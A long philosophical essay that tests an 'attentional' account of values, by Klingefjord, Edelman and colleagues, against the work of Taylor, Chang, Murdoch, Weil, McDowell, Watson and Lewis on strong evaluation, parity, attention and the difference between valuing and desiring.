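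This reply also answers a related charge, that Taylor over-intellectualises ordinary moral life. Abbey and Laitinen both say that strong evaluations can be tacit. Taylor came to regret the word "evaluation", partly, Laitinen says, because it suggests that the valuing must be reflective. However, the 1976 essay describes the strong evaluator as someone who has "a vocabulary of worth" and can say why one option is better, whereas the simple weigher can only feel that it is. The nurse may have no more to say than the simple weigher. If she still counts as a strong evaluator, then having a vocabulary can't be what separates the two, and the distinction depends mostly on a hypothetical question about how she would take the loss.

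### Must there be something for evaluations to be right about?

Taylor goes further in his later writings, claiming that strong evaluations purport to track a reality that people can get wrong. Paul Johnston, another critic whom Meijer discusses, thinks that strong evaluations need not purport to track any reality. Someone who wants to be famous can judge her other desires by whether they help or hinder her, while accepting that her ambition is just a disposition she happens to have. Johnston concludes that people can form intentions and make choices without believing in any correct standard of conduct.

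Meijer objects that Johnston treats all goals as weakly evaluated from the outset, and so never considers the experience Taylor describes. Taylor asks whether we would be as willing to lose our concern about people being tortured as our preference for a flavour of ice cream. Hardly anyone would, but this shows only how people regard their concern. Someone who thinks that values depend on human attitudes can be just as unwilling to lose it. As a description of people, strong evaluation requires that they treat some standards as independent of what they currently want. Whether the standards really are independent is a further question, and Meijer admits that Taylor's views on it are tentative.

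Taylor also writes of "moral sources", things such as God or nature that make other things good and that strengthen people's commitment to the good when they love them. Laitinen's reading is realist, since he accepts that the worth of an option does not depend on anyone's response to it. But in *Strong Evaluation Without Moral Sources* (2008), he says he thinks Taylor's account can do without moral sources. That seems right, since someone can see that cruelty is base without knowing what ultimately makes it so. In *Ethics in a Realistic Spirit* (2025), Burleigh instead reads Taylor as trying to get beyond the opposition between realism and anti-realism by making explicit the background against which people's commitments make sense.

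The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepts that people understand themselves through strong evaluations, but he limits these evaluations to questions about what a good life is for a particular person or community. He thinks questions of justice need norms that everyone affected could accept, whatever their identities. On this view, a monk can be right that silence belongs to his way of life without having a reason to impose it on his neighbours.

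### How close is this to the attentional account?

Taylor's 1976 essay does not define values as non-instrumental criteria used in choice, although Klingefjord and colleagues credit him with that definition. He is wary of the word "value", which he associates with Nietzsche and the idea that people create what they value. The definition also doesn't match his distinction between strong and weak evaluation, because it includes some weak evaluations. In Taylor's standard case of weak evaluation, the hungry swimmer wants lunch for the pleasure of eating, which is a non-instrumental criterion he uses in choice.

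Laitinen's interpretation supports the formula more than Taylor's own words do, because Laitinen takes strong evaluations to rest on distinctions of non-instrumental value. But he adds that the values must be important and that the person must strongly identify with them. He thinks an exhilarating holiday and a relaxing one both have non-instrumental value, though only of a minor kind.

Klingefjord and colleagues go beyond the formula by requiring that the person consider attending to something part of living well. This brings their 2024 definition much closer to Taylor's text. Taylor says that a courageous life consists partly in withstanding cowardly impulses, which is the same kind of part-whole claim that Edelman makes about honesty and friendship.

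Some of Edelman's values still look weak by Taylor's standard. Taste, as Edelman describes it, has no opposite that he looks down on, although he thinks his life would be poorer without attention to it and "more or less fulfilling" is on Taylor's list. A person can value taste without thinking it base to eat dull porridge while reading the news. The attentional account therefore includes pleasures and forms of appreciation that Taylor might assign to the simple weigher. It also leaves out some of Taylor's examples of fundamental evaluations, such as the belief that some cause is the worthiest one to serve and the sense that belonging to a certain community is essential to who one is. Neither specifies what to look for in a choice, and the first may be what Edelman calls a social vision.

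The largest difference between the two accounts is that Taylor's strong evaluator judges her own desires and the kind of life they belong to, whereas an attentional policy is usually directed at the situation. A hostess who looks out for guests who seem ill at ease is thinking about them, not her motives. One can connect the accounts by treating the list of things she looks for as the content of her value, and her view that a good life includes looking for them as the strong evaluation. Taylor's "stance of attention" is directed at a person's own half-formed sense of what matters, so it is not a precedent for the list. It is closer to what the hostess would do if someone asked her to put her value into words. If Taylor is right about articulation, answering could change the value a little.

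The moral graph's judgements of wisdom are also a counterpart to epistemic gain. Participants can judge somebody else's change of values, however, whereas the man who sorted out love and resentment had been confused himself and could identify his mistake.

The attentional account still leaves out part of Taylor's idea, because a list of what the hostess attends to does not include what she would be ashamed of, such as seating people by how useful they are to her. Two hostesses could look out for the same uneasy guests, one because she thinks it would be base to enjoy a party while somebody was miserable, and the other because she finds putting people at ease one of the pleasures of a full life. On the attentional account they have the same value, but in Taylor's terms only the first has clearly made a strong evaluation.

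## How do values guide a choice when neither option is better?

Ruth Chang, the other philosopher on whom the attentional account mainly draws, writes about hard choices, in which each option is better in some respects but neither seems better overall. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, starts from the premise that one thing can be better than another only with respect to something, which she calls the "covering consideration". Someone who says that Mozart is better than Michelangelo still has to say whether they mean at chess, at spelling or in creativity. The covering consideration may just be a label for a list. "Goodness as a career", for instance, can stand for pay, interesting work, congenial colleagues and time for a family.

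Most people who write about choice treat comparisons of value like comparisons of length. They assume that if neither option is better and the two are not equally good, they cannot be compared. Chang argues that such options can still be comparable, in which case she calls them "on a par".

### A small raise

Suppose a student is choosing between careers as a corporate lawyer and as a philosopher, and neither seems better. Then the lawyer's salary goes up by $1,000. The legal career is now slightly better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good to begin with, the raise would have made the legal career better, because whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. So the original legal career was neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the philosophical one.

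Ronald de Sousa introduced this small-improvement argument in 1974, and Joseph Raz later used it to argue that such options are incomparable. The argument depends on the judgement that neither career is better. But one career might be better, or the two might be exactly equal, without the student being able to tell.

Chang answers with the example of someone comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of jasmine tea. He can judge that neither tastes better to him, and that a slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. He has tasted both, so it is hard to see what he could have missed about his own tastes. A sceptic could accept this for drinks but not for careers, where people have less authority about which option is better. So Chang also imagines an appointments committee that has studied everything two candidates have written, argued about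 it at length and concluded that neither shows more philosophical talent. The committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, and anyone who thinks it is mistaken should explain why careful people make this mistake so often.

That reply is less conclusive, since a committee can be both thorough and wrong. But Chang has another version of the argument that does not rely on a judgement about any particular pair. If the lawyer's salary is low enough, the legal career is worse than the philosopher's, and if it is high enough, the legal career is better. Assume that one dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary either, because then fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar raise would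 turn a worse career into a better one. Someone who blames ignorance can still reject the assumption, but must then believe that there is an exact salary at which law overtakes philosophy.

### Incomparable, vague or on a par

If Chang is right that a justified choice requires comparable options, Raz's conclusion that the options are incomparable would mean that many important choices can't be justified. Chang replies to Raz with the chaining argument. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are related in creativity as the two careers are in goodness. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ends with a hopeless sculptor whom Chang names Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. It is hard to believe that the small difference between one sculptor and the next could make one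 comparable with Mozart and the other not. If it never does, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

Chang admits that small changes can have this effect when a fixed rule decides what is comparable. Suppose one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If Ann has 10 units of well-being and Ben has 9 in one state, and Ann has 9 and Ben has 10 in another, the two states are incomparable. If Ann gains one unit in the second state, it becomes better than the first. Chang therefore limits the chaining argument to cases in which people can trade off one respect against another, as they do with a high salary and pleasant surroundings.

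The argument also resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough grains does. The puzzle arises because "heap" is vague, and John Broome explains hard choices by vagueness too. On his view, it may be neither true nor false that one career is better than another, much as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

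Chang replies that people can settle borderline cases of baldness arbitrarily. Someone who has to sort the man as bald or not bald may as well toss a coin, and has no real disagreement with a colleague who sorts him the other way. But two people who disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo have something to argue about. This is even clearer when they disagree about whether keeping a promise is morally better than making many people happy, since they can't settle that by stipulating a new meaning for "morally better".

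This is a good reason not to treat "better" just like "bald", though Chang allows that there may be another kind of vagueness whose borderline cases stay open to argument. The chaining argument is more open to objection. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it relies on the vagueness of "comparable", and that Chang fails to show that the word is not vague. Even a precise word would not help Chang much, because there might then be a sharp boundary somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo where comparability ends. The small raise is strong evidence that some options are neither better, worse nor equally good, but the evidence that they are still comparable is weaker.

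### Honesty against tact

A person who judges that one career is better overall, or that two are on a par, has to consider pay, interest and everything else together. Chang (2004) argues in *All Things Considered* that "all things considered" usually stands for a more comprehensive value, which has the competing values as parts and determines how much each of them counts. In her sense, one value is part of another if having the first helps to make up having the second. For example, originality and clarity are parts of philosophical talent, which determines how much one candidate's originality counts against another's clarity.

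Klingefjord and colleagues adopt this idea and mention honesty and tact as two values that a third might balance. Suppose a woman asks a friend what he thinks of her novel, whose middle chapters are dull. Honesty favours telling her so, while tact favours praising only the opening, which is good. If she is about to send the book to publishers, honesty matters more, and tact mostly affects how he puts it. If she asks at the launch party, when the book is already printed, his opinion is the same, but telling her matters much less.

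A more comprehensive value could explain why. He might care about helping her make the book as good as it can be and enjoy having made it. Honesty about the middle chapters is a large part of that while she can still change them, and a small part once she can't. This value has no ordinary name, but someone who has it knows what to look for in both conversations.

Chang thinks many comprehensive values are nameless, which makes them easy to overlook. In her example, two secretaries in 1950 agree that a boss who demands sexual favours from a secretary who wants to keep her job is worse than one who treats predatory behaviour as a joke. They are weighing exploitation, disrespect and chauvinism, but have no term for sexual harassment, which includes all three.

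In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang describes a choice between a first-rate philosopher who is a mediocre teacher and a first-rate teacher who is only an adequate philosopher. A research university has more reason to appoint the philosopher, while a teaching college may have more reason to appoint the teacher. The candidates' abilities are the same in both cases, so the abilities alone can't determine how much each one matters. This counts against a simpler theory, that values determine their own relative importance as physical forces determine how they interact. Facts about the institution help explain the difference, but Chang argues that something must explain why those facts matter as they do. A purpose or principle could explain it only by relying on some idea of what matters in the choice, which she takes to be a more comprehensive value.

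Chang extends this to conflicts between morality and self-interest. A runner leading a marathon sees a stranger drowning in a pond, and clearly ought to stop. Chang thinks this judgement is as easy as choosing a highly original philosopher over one who is just a bit more sensitive to history. Since philosophical talent explains the choice between the philosophers, she sees no reason to explain the runner's case differently.

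However, Chang says little about what makes a comprehensive value more than a list. She compares it to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which determines how the pieces fit together, and admits that she resorts to a metaphor because she is stuck. She does offer a test for telling a genuine comprehensive value from an arbitrary combination. If the value is genuine, someone who gives its parts the wrong weights is making a mistake. Nobody would know how to rank a corkscrew, an equation and a plate of sushi by usefulness, mathematical beauty and taste combined, and someone who announced that beauty counts ten times as much as taste would be inventing a formula. The test is useful, but a person can believe that there are right and wrong weights without believing that a further value fixes them. *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* also criticises Chang's case against the rival theories.

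### When reasons run out

Even a comprehensive value may not settle a choice, because two options can be on a par with respect to it. Chang's *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009) describes someone choosing between careers as a philosopher and a trapeze artist. After a long investigation, she is as sure that her reasons favour neither career as she is that she turned off the lights. It would be irrational to go over those reasons again, but odd to pick a career as she might pick a can of soup. People in this position often keep deliberating, and Chang asks what they could still be deliberating about.

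Raz suggests that when reasons don't settle a choice, people use the will to settle it. Chang replies that willing an option can't give them more reason to choose it. If the potassium in a banana and the vitamin C in a pear don't settle which to have for dessert, letting the potassium settle it because someone has willed the banana would count the potassium twice. Willing an option can even count against it. If someone has to choose between betraying a friend and letting a stranger suffer, willing the suffering may make that option worse.

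Chang proposes that people can will something to be a reason. The would-be acrobat can take the thrill of performing as her reason to join the circus, which gives the thrill force as a reason beyond any it already had. She can also use something that was irrelevant to her choice, such as a cousin's whim or the delight of wearing sequins, as long as it counts in favour of the option. The new reason may or may not tip the balance. By choosing this way, a person helps determine what kind of life she has most reason to live. This is why most people can pick a dinner at random but not a career, although a chef might not be able to pick a dinner that way.

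*Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang, 2013) applies this to love. A woman who has been seeing Harry on and off for years may have good reasons both to commit to him and not to. If she commits, she wills that his interests be reasons for her. She may then have a reason to give Harry a kidney, though she would have no such reason to give one to the man who makes her coffee. She can make this kind of commitment by herself, but a promise would require Harry to know about it.

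The main difficulty, called the bootstrapping objection, is that if people could create reasons by willing them, they could apparently justify anything by deciding to do it. Christine Korsgaard holds that the will is the source of people's reasons, and Gerald Cohen objected with the example of a Mafioso who wills himself a reason to murder a rival. Chang replies that on her own view, a person can create a reason only when her given reasons don't settle the choice. The Mafioso's given reasons are decisively against murder, so he can't create a reason for it. Chang accepts that people can commit to serial murder, so he can still commit himself to the killing, but on her view this doesn't justify it.

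Chang's reply deals with the Mafioso, but bootstrapping is puzzling in innocent cases too. Suppose philosophy and the circus are on a par on Monday, and on Tuesday the acrobat creates a reason to choose the circus by an act of will. By Wednesday it may be a mistake for her to choose philosophy. It is strange that she could make it a mistake this way, especially if she could cancel the reason just as easily. Chang can answer that people form themselves through their commitments and so don't drop them lightly, but this doesn't explain what would be wrong with dropping one.

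### Sartre's young man

In his 1976 essay, Taylor criticises Jean-Paul Sartre's more extreme view of what the will can do. Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother, who depended on him, and leaving to join the Resistance. Sartre thought that no principle could settle this, so the young man had to make a "radical choice", one that rests on no reasons and creates his values. Taylor replies that the example undermines Sartre's theory, because the young man is torn only if his mother and his country both have claims on him that he did not choose. If his choices created these claims, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void, and he could create an equally terrible dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream. Taylor accepts that a person may have to choose between two strong evaluations with nothing further to decide the matter, but he denies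 that a person can choose the evaluations themselves in this way.

Most of this criticism does not count against Chang's view. For her, too, the young man's dilemma comes from claims he did not create, and his will has a role only if those claims don't settle what he should do. She also rejects a leap made for no reason, because leaping toward an option gives a person no further reason to choose it. If the young man commits to his mother, he makes her need count for more in his decision, but his country still has a claim on him.

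Taylor and Chang disagree more about what a person should do when she is stuck. Chang lists Taylor among the philosophers who think that reasons only seem to run out, because people have not yet fully articulated them. This fits Taylor's advice to look again, but it fits his discussion of the young man less well, since he allows that the two claims may simply conflict. Suppose the young man lies awake thinking of his mother alone in the house. Taylor would say that he is trying to understand what he owes her and could get it wrong. On Chang's view, he may already understand what he owes her and be deciding whether to make it his reason, in which case there may be no right answer. The young man might not be able to tell whether he is trying to understand or deciding.

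These views are compatible if the young man first tries to articulate what matters and commits only when he can get no further. The sequins example is harder to reconcile with Taylor, because someone who gave up philosophy for sequins and thought her will had made them a good enough reason would look to him a lot like Sartre's chooser. The attentional account has so far not adopted this part of Chang's view, so it can draw on both philosophers without contradiction.

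### When is one value wiser than another?

Klingefjord and colleagues define wisdom using Chang's comprehensive value and Taylor's idea of epistemic gain. A person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs to choose by the second in that context. One possible reason is that the wiser value adequately balances the other with further things that matter. For example, the novelist's friend may once have chosen his words by honesty alone but no longer needs to.

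In Chang's theory, comprehensive values explain why a choice is correct, and people can choose correctly without having them in mind. The attentional account gives these values a new role, because people learn to choose by them and so must be able to attend to them. Edelman thinks his use of "value" is compatible with Chang's, because applying a criterion is something a person does when choosing. But Chang's usage is broader. In one of her examples, a diner weighs cost, healthfulness and taste, and cost is part of the value that settles the choice, whereas Edelman did not count cost among his values at the supermarket.

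A more comprehensive value is also not always wiser. Chang suggests that Miss America judges, who assess talent, community spirit, beauty and poise in a swimsuit, may be relying on a dated notion of femininity that unites these criteria. If a woman who used to judge herself by talent and community spirit starts judging herself by this notion, she adopts a more comprehensive value without becoming wiser. The definition can exclude this case because it requires an adequate balance, but Chang's theory provides no way to recognise one.

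Klingefjord and colleagues overstate Chang's contribution when they also credit her, along with Isaac Levi, with putting this kind of definition on "sound mathematical foundations" by showing how to calculate preferences from values. *All Things Considered* contains no such calculation, and her work on parity makes one harder to construct. Standard utility functions give each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger, which leaves no room for parity as a fourth relation. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang offers a proof that parity is also incompatible with representing an option's value by an interval.

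Parity can apply to wisdom too, since "wiser" is a comparison. Suppose a friend is grieving, and one person looks for what she has not managed to say, while another looks for chances to make her laugh. Neither value seems wiser. Now suppose the second person also learns to notice when a joke would feel like a brush-off. His value is wiser than it was, but it still doesn't seem wiser than the first person's, so, as with the lawyer's raise, the two values were not equally wise to begin with. Somebody might find a third value that includes both and shows when each is appropriate, but that value could also be on a par with some other way of treating grieving friends.

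The definition allows for this, because it does not require one of any two values to be wiser than the other. But the moral graph records only judgements that one value is wiser than another. If two values have no link between them, they may be on a par, they may be equally wise, or nobody may have compared them.

Someone who finds no wiser value could still commit to one of the two options. Under Edelman's 2021 definition, the commitment alone would not give them a new value, because it is not a constitutive judgement. Under the 2024 definition, it can lead to a new value. If the acrobat commits to a life of thrills, starts to look for them in her choices, and comes to regard looking for them as part of living well, she has a constitutive attentional policy. Attention still played a part, because she could only make a reason out of something she had noticed in the circus's favour. But if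 her reasons really had run out, she could not have learned from closer attention to the two careers that she should give thrills this place in her life.

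## Is noticing what matters already part of acting well?

Chang's would-be acrobat finds that her reasons favour neither career, and then she commits herself. Iris Murdoch, an Irish-British philosopher and novelist, would have asked what she had been paying attention to for the previous ten years. In her 1964 Yale Review essay *The Idea of Perfection*, Murdoch accepts that painful choices often come with a feeling of emptiness, as if no reason could settle them. But she argues that how people look at things, day after day, gradually shapes what they want and which options they can see. She writes that "most of the business of choosing is already over" by the time they face an important choice.

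Edelman makes a similar point about the witty remark, that he had been looking for a funny angle well before he spoke. Murdoch also claims that looking at something well is a moral achievement, even if it never leads to a choice.

### The mother-in-law

Murdoch's example is a mother, M, who feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, pert and tiresomely juvenile. M is a very correct person, so she behaves beautifully to D. But she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully youthful rather than juvenile. Her behaviour doesn't change, because it was already faultless. Murdoch asks us to suppose that D has emigrated or died, so that whatever happens must happen in M's mind.

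Murdoch uses the example against a view she finds in the philosopher Stuart Hampshire and, with variations, in many of his contemporaries. On this view, a person is essentially a will that makes changes in the public world, and what happens in the mind between actions is only their shadow. Murdoch compares this to visiting a shop, where the customer enters completely free, assesses the goods objectively and picks one. The more goods he can tell apart, the more he has to choose from.

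The argument for this view is that people learn what "deciding" means by watching someone say he has decided and then act. Nobody can check a private decision, so there seems to be no more to deciding than what others can observe. By this argument, M has done nothing. At most, if she spoke her mind about D today, she would use different words than she would have three years ago. Murdoch replies that this could be true of someone in whose mind nothing had happened in between, whereas M has resisted the temptation to enjoy caricatures of D and has tried to be fair to her. Novels are full of such struggles, and readers easily recognise them.

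A critic could say that a case in which M can't act doesn't show that thoughts matter when people can act. Perhaps readers approve of M only because contempt usually shows in the end. But most of them will still approve even when Murdoch supposes that D has moved abroad, and on the view she is attacking, there is nothing to approve of. Murdoch doesn't rank insight above action, and she calls action obviously important in itself.

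It is harder to say why M's second view of D is the right one. M need not have learned any new facts, and the same loud evening could strike her as noisy or as gay. Murdoch concedes that some people would say M was deluding herself, perhaps because she was reluctant to think her son had made a mistake, but asks the reader to imagine a case in which love or justice moved M. Taylor's idea of epistemic gain helps a little, because M can name the jealousy and snobbery that distorted her first view, though affection for her son could still be distorting the second.

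### Weil on waiting

Murdoch borrowed the word "attention" from Simone Weil, a French philosopher and Christian mystic. Murdoch uses it for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality", and prefers "looking" as the neutral word. Weil (1951) argues in *Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies* that the real purpose of learning geometry or Latin is to train the attention that pupils will need for prayer.

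Weil observes that when a teacher tells pupils to pay attention, they frown, hold their breath and stiffen their muscles, but two minutes later they can't say what they were attending to. For her, real attention means suspending thought and leaving the mind empty and ready for its object. What the pupils already know stays within reach, but they don't focus on it, just as a man looking straight ahead from a mountain sees the forests below without looking at them. Weil blames every wrong translation and every absurdity in geometry on pupils seizing an idea too hastily because they search for it instead of waiting.

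Simone Weil thinks that love of one's neighbour consists of a kind of attention. She illustrates this with a legend in which the Grail belongs to the first person who asks its wounded guardian, "What are you going through?" Someone who can ask this recognises the sufferer as a person exactly like themselves, and not as a specimen of the category "unfortunate".

Murdoch dropped the religious purpose and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, made attention more active than it is in Weil. The entry also distinguishes two things Murdoch calls attention: trying to see someone justly and succeeding. M could try for years and fail, and accuracy isn't enough for success either. In Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, Julius King is very perceptive about other people's vanity and uses what he sees to manipulate them.

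### What stands out

John McDowell, whom Murdoch influenced, used the idea of moral vision to explain action. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he describes a kind person as someone reliably sensitive to what situations require. She need not be able to put this into words, and she may even lack the concept of kindness and think of what she does only as "the thing to do".

Suppose a kind person misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble and open to comfort. Her concern for her friends and this friend's need for comfort are enough to explain why she stays with her friend. But they would equally explain why someone stayed while thinking that, on this occasion, she ought to be elsewhere. McDowell therefore adds that the kind person sees her friend's trouble as the salient fact among all those she could have dwelt on, which reflects her idea of how to live.

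McDowell holds that the salient fact silences the attractions of the party instead of outweighing them, so in this situation they give her no reason to leave. He follows Aristotle in distinguishing virtue from self-control. If she weighed the party against her friend and felt drawn to the party, she would only be controlling herself. Murdoch goes further, saying that someone who attended properly would have no choices left to make.

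Some philosophers reply that a virtuous person can see missing the party as a real loss without being tempted to go. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that this compromise is unstable. If virtue can involve a loss, and a good person can justifiably feel bad about it, there is no principled reason why she could not also feel torn. That seems right, but the best response may be to give up the sharp line between virtue and self-control. A woman who misses her sister's wedding to sit with a suicidal friend is no worse for feeling torn.

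Silencing also differs from the competition between policies that Edelman describes, in which looking for one thing crowds out another. McDowell explains in a note that whether courage requires facing a danger depends partly on how grave the danger is compared with what is at stake. The danger stops being a reason to run only once courage requires facing it. A man so absorbed in comforting his friend that he forgets to collect his daughter from school has overlooked her claim on him, not silenced it.

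In *Moral Perception and Particularity*, Lawrence Blum complains that moral philosophy's focus on rules and choices has hidden the question of how people come to perceive situations as they do. In one of his cases, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman is standing near them with two full shopping bags. John sees her, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable, so only Joan has to choose whether to offer her seat. If John regularly misses such things, that is a fault in him, even though he never decided against helping anyone.

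Another of Blum's characters, a manager named Theresa, has to make arrangements for Julio, an employee with a painful leg condition. She knows that the law requires this, but she doesn't fully take in his pain and offers him less than he needs. She lets him down even though she knows the right rule and that it applies to him.

### Rules, reasons and exceptions

McDowell doubts that a better rule would solve this kind of problem, because he thinks no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows. However carefully someone wrote the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike them as wrong. He anticipates the objection that acting consistently must mean following some rule, and answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man who has been adding 2 each time reaches 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008, and won't admit to a mistake. Nothing he wrote up to 1000 ruled this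 out. People continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as similar. If even arithmetic depends on such a sense, ethics is no less rational for depending on it openly.

McDowell also denies that a person can fully have one virtue without the others. Sometimes the important fact about a decision is that one person has a right to it, even though it will upset someone else. Someone who was merely gentle would get this wrong, so genuine kindness has to include a sensitivity to fairness, and by the same reasoning to everything else that matters. On the attentional account, however, people can acquire values one at a time, and someone with no interest in fairness can still look out for uneasy guests. The nearest equivalent to McDowell's single sensitivity is a more comprehensive value. But he denies that anyone could rank their concerns in advance, even for each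 type of situation, so he would expect any written version of such a value to be incomplete and to end in "and so on".

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, attacks moral principles from another direction. Particularism is the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. Dancy supports it with holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing, or against it, in another. For example, the wit of a remark is a reason to make it at a dull dinner, but it makes the remark worse if a colleague has just told the table that his father is dying.

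However, holism is compatible with principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that a principle can specify when a feature counts, and Brad Hooker defends principles similarly. The principle "Wit counts in favour of a remark unless a listener is in distress" allows wit to count in some cases and not in others. Particularists need a further argument that nobody could complete the list of exceptions. McDowell's objection would apply even to a complete list, because somebody would still have to recognise distress in a colleague who is smiling.

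Comparing this recognition to sight raises its own difficulty, because whether wit counts for or against a remark depends on the rest of the evening, and nobody can see that in the remark alone. Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, warns that holism can lead particularists who rely on the perceptual metaphor into a kind of atomistic empiricism, in which moral facts are simply given to the observer. This warning applies less to McDowell than the metaphor suggests, since he says that seeing a case in the right light can take effort, and that arguments and a skilful description can help.

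Holism is compatible with a policy of looking for something, because a person can always look for signs of distress and let what she finds count differently on different evenings. It is harder to reconcile with the 2024 version of the account, in which policies are criteria for keeping or dropping options, because a criterion that always favoured the witty remark would sometimes be wrong. That version therefore depends heavily on the condition that a policy applies only in certain contexts.

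### Can a list make someone blind?

In a related essay, Murdoch says that acting well when the time comes depends, perhaps largely, on "the quality of our habitual objects of attention". This sounds like a recommendation to adopt good attentional policies. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God and Good*, describes the essay as partly therapeutic, because Murdoch wants to help people become better as well as to explain what goodness is. Adopting such policies is one way people could try to become better.

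But M doesn't need a policy to look again at one particular woman, and she isn't choosing between options when she does. Edelman could say that she chooses where to direct her attention, and that fairness to D is her criterion. This describes what she is trying to do, but not whether she sees D accurately. A mother-in-law who resolves to look for the good in her son's wife may imagine charms that the woman doesn't have. She has a value in Edelman's sense if she thinks that a good life includes such generosity, but she hasn't seen her son's wife as she is. This doesn't refute Edelman's definition, since a definition of values doesn't have to define virtue, but it does mean that knowing what someone looks for is a poor guide to how well she sees.

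Weil thought people go wrong by searching, so she would object to looking out for something in the first place. A hostess who looks out for guests who seem ill at ease will watch for silence, fidgeting and people standing alone. A guest who lost his job that morning may be the loudest person in the room. Her value makes her less likely to notice that he is ill at ease, because he shows none of the signs she is watching for.

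Limiting a policy to certain contexts offers some protection against this. The hostess follows hers at parties and would drop it at a hospital bedside. But she has to notice when the context has changed, and nothing about the loud guest suggests that it has. Revising the policy offers more protection. If she hears about his job the next day, she may start listening for cheerfulness that sounds forced. She may even describe her policy in the same words but understand them more deeply, as Murdoch says people do with courage, which they picture differently at forty than at twenty. Still, the hostess learned of her mistake only because she came across something she was not looking for, in this case by luck. If she attended only to what her policies specified, she could never find out what was wrong with them. The attentional account therefore relies on a looser kind of attention that its definitions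 leave out.

The attentional account can accommodate some of this attention, because asking "What are you going through?" could be a policy. Someone could make a habit of asking it, at least silently, and waiting for the answer without deciding in advance what it will be, and she could regard this as part of living well. The policy directs her attention without specifying what she will find, so it seems less likely than a list of signs to make her miss something. Weil would add that nearly everyone who thinks they can attend to a sufferer in this way is mistaken.

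Some of what directs attention is not a policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Murdoch for neglecting stereotypes, which people absorb from their society without choosing them and often without knowing that they have them. M's class snobbery is partly of this kind. A hostess who has absorbed the idea that staff can be ignored may sincerely look out for uneasy guests and fail to notice that a waiter is close to tears. Edelman can say that this idea is not one of her values, because she doesn't consider it part of living well, but it still affects whose unease she notices.

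The hostess's attention is at fault even though she has no false belief about the waiter. Sebastian Watzl understands attention as giving some parts of one's mental life priority over others, and he argues that philosophy needs an ethics of attention. If attention is a matter of priority, it can be wrong even when everything a person notices is true. The hostess has correctly noticed that a guest is slightly bored, but the waiter's distress matters more.

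To correct her priorities, the hostess needs some view of what matters more, and Murdoch thinks people get such views by attending. Silvia Panizza, who develops Murdoch's ideas, holds that people perceive moral properties directly but that their concepts deeply shape what they perceive. If so, the hostess can't compare her priorities with a view of the room that her concepts haven't shaped, and she may need someone else to point out the waiter. Murdoch thought M could get similar help from someone who knew D and whose way of describing people M could begin to understand. She also warned that new words can make people see worse, and that "a smart set of concepts" can corrupt them very efficiently.

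## How can a value be told apart from a desire or a goal?

Desires direct people's attention, as stereotypes do. A man who gave up smoking last week notices cigarettes in the street, although he would much rather not. If values are things people attend to, Edelman needs a way to distinguish what this man values from what he merely wants. He proposes a set of interview questions to do this, but philosophers had already been working on the distinction for decades.

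### Wanting and valuing

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes two people who want to do something they don't value at all. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees any good in the act, not even a good that other considerations outweigh.

Such desires can also last for years. Watson contrasts a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil with a celibate who has decided that abstinence will give him the most fulfilling life. The celibate thinks he is giving up something good for something better, whereas the other man thinks he is giving up nothing.

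Watson argues that we can't tell whether a person values something just from the fact that she wants it, because the same desire can have several sources. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because she enjoys eating, so an interviewer would have to find out why she wants to eat. Edelman also bases his distinction on a person's reasons. An employee may listen for vague phrases in his own speech because he fears his boss, while a friend may do so because she cares about candour.

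Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that they would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good life. This excludes some strong feelings that come only from upbringing, such as the guilt that a woman raised to think divorce wicked may feel about leaving a marriage she sees no reason to continue. It can include pleasures, though. People value meals partly because hunger makes eating enjoyable, and many would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced food. Edelman's reason for counting taste as a value is similar.

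David Lewis's account is simpler. He writes that "valuing is just desiring to desire" (quoted in Tenen, 2022, *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*). *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999, first published in 1989) then defines a value as something people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Watson had already criticised Frankfurt's similar use of second-order desires, pointing out that a desire about a desire is just one more desire, and that a person might not care which of these desires wins. Frankfurt imagined a man who wants to crave heroin because he is curious about addiction. On Lewis's formula as it stands, this man values heroin. Lewis could exclude desires that come from curiosity, but then he would have to explain which reasons for wanting a desire are the right ones.

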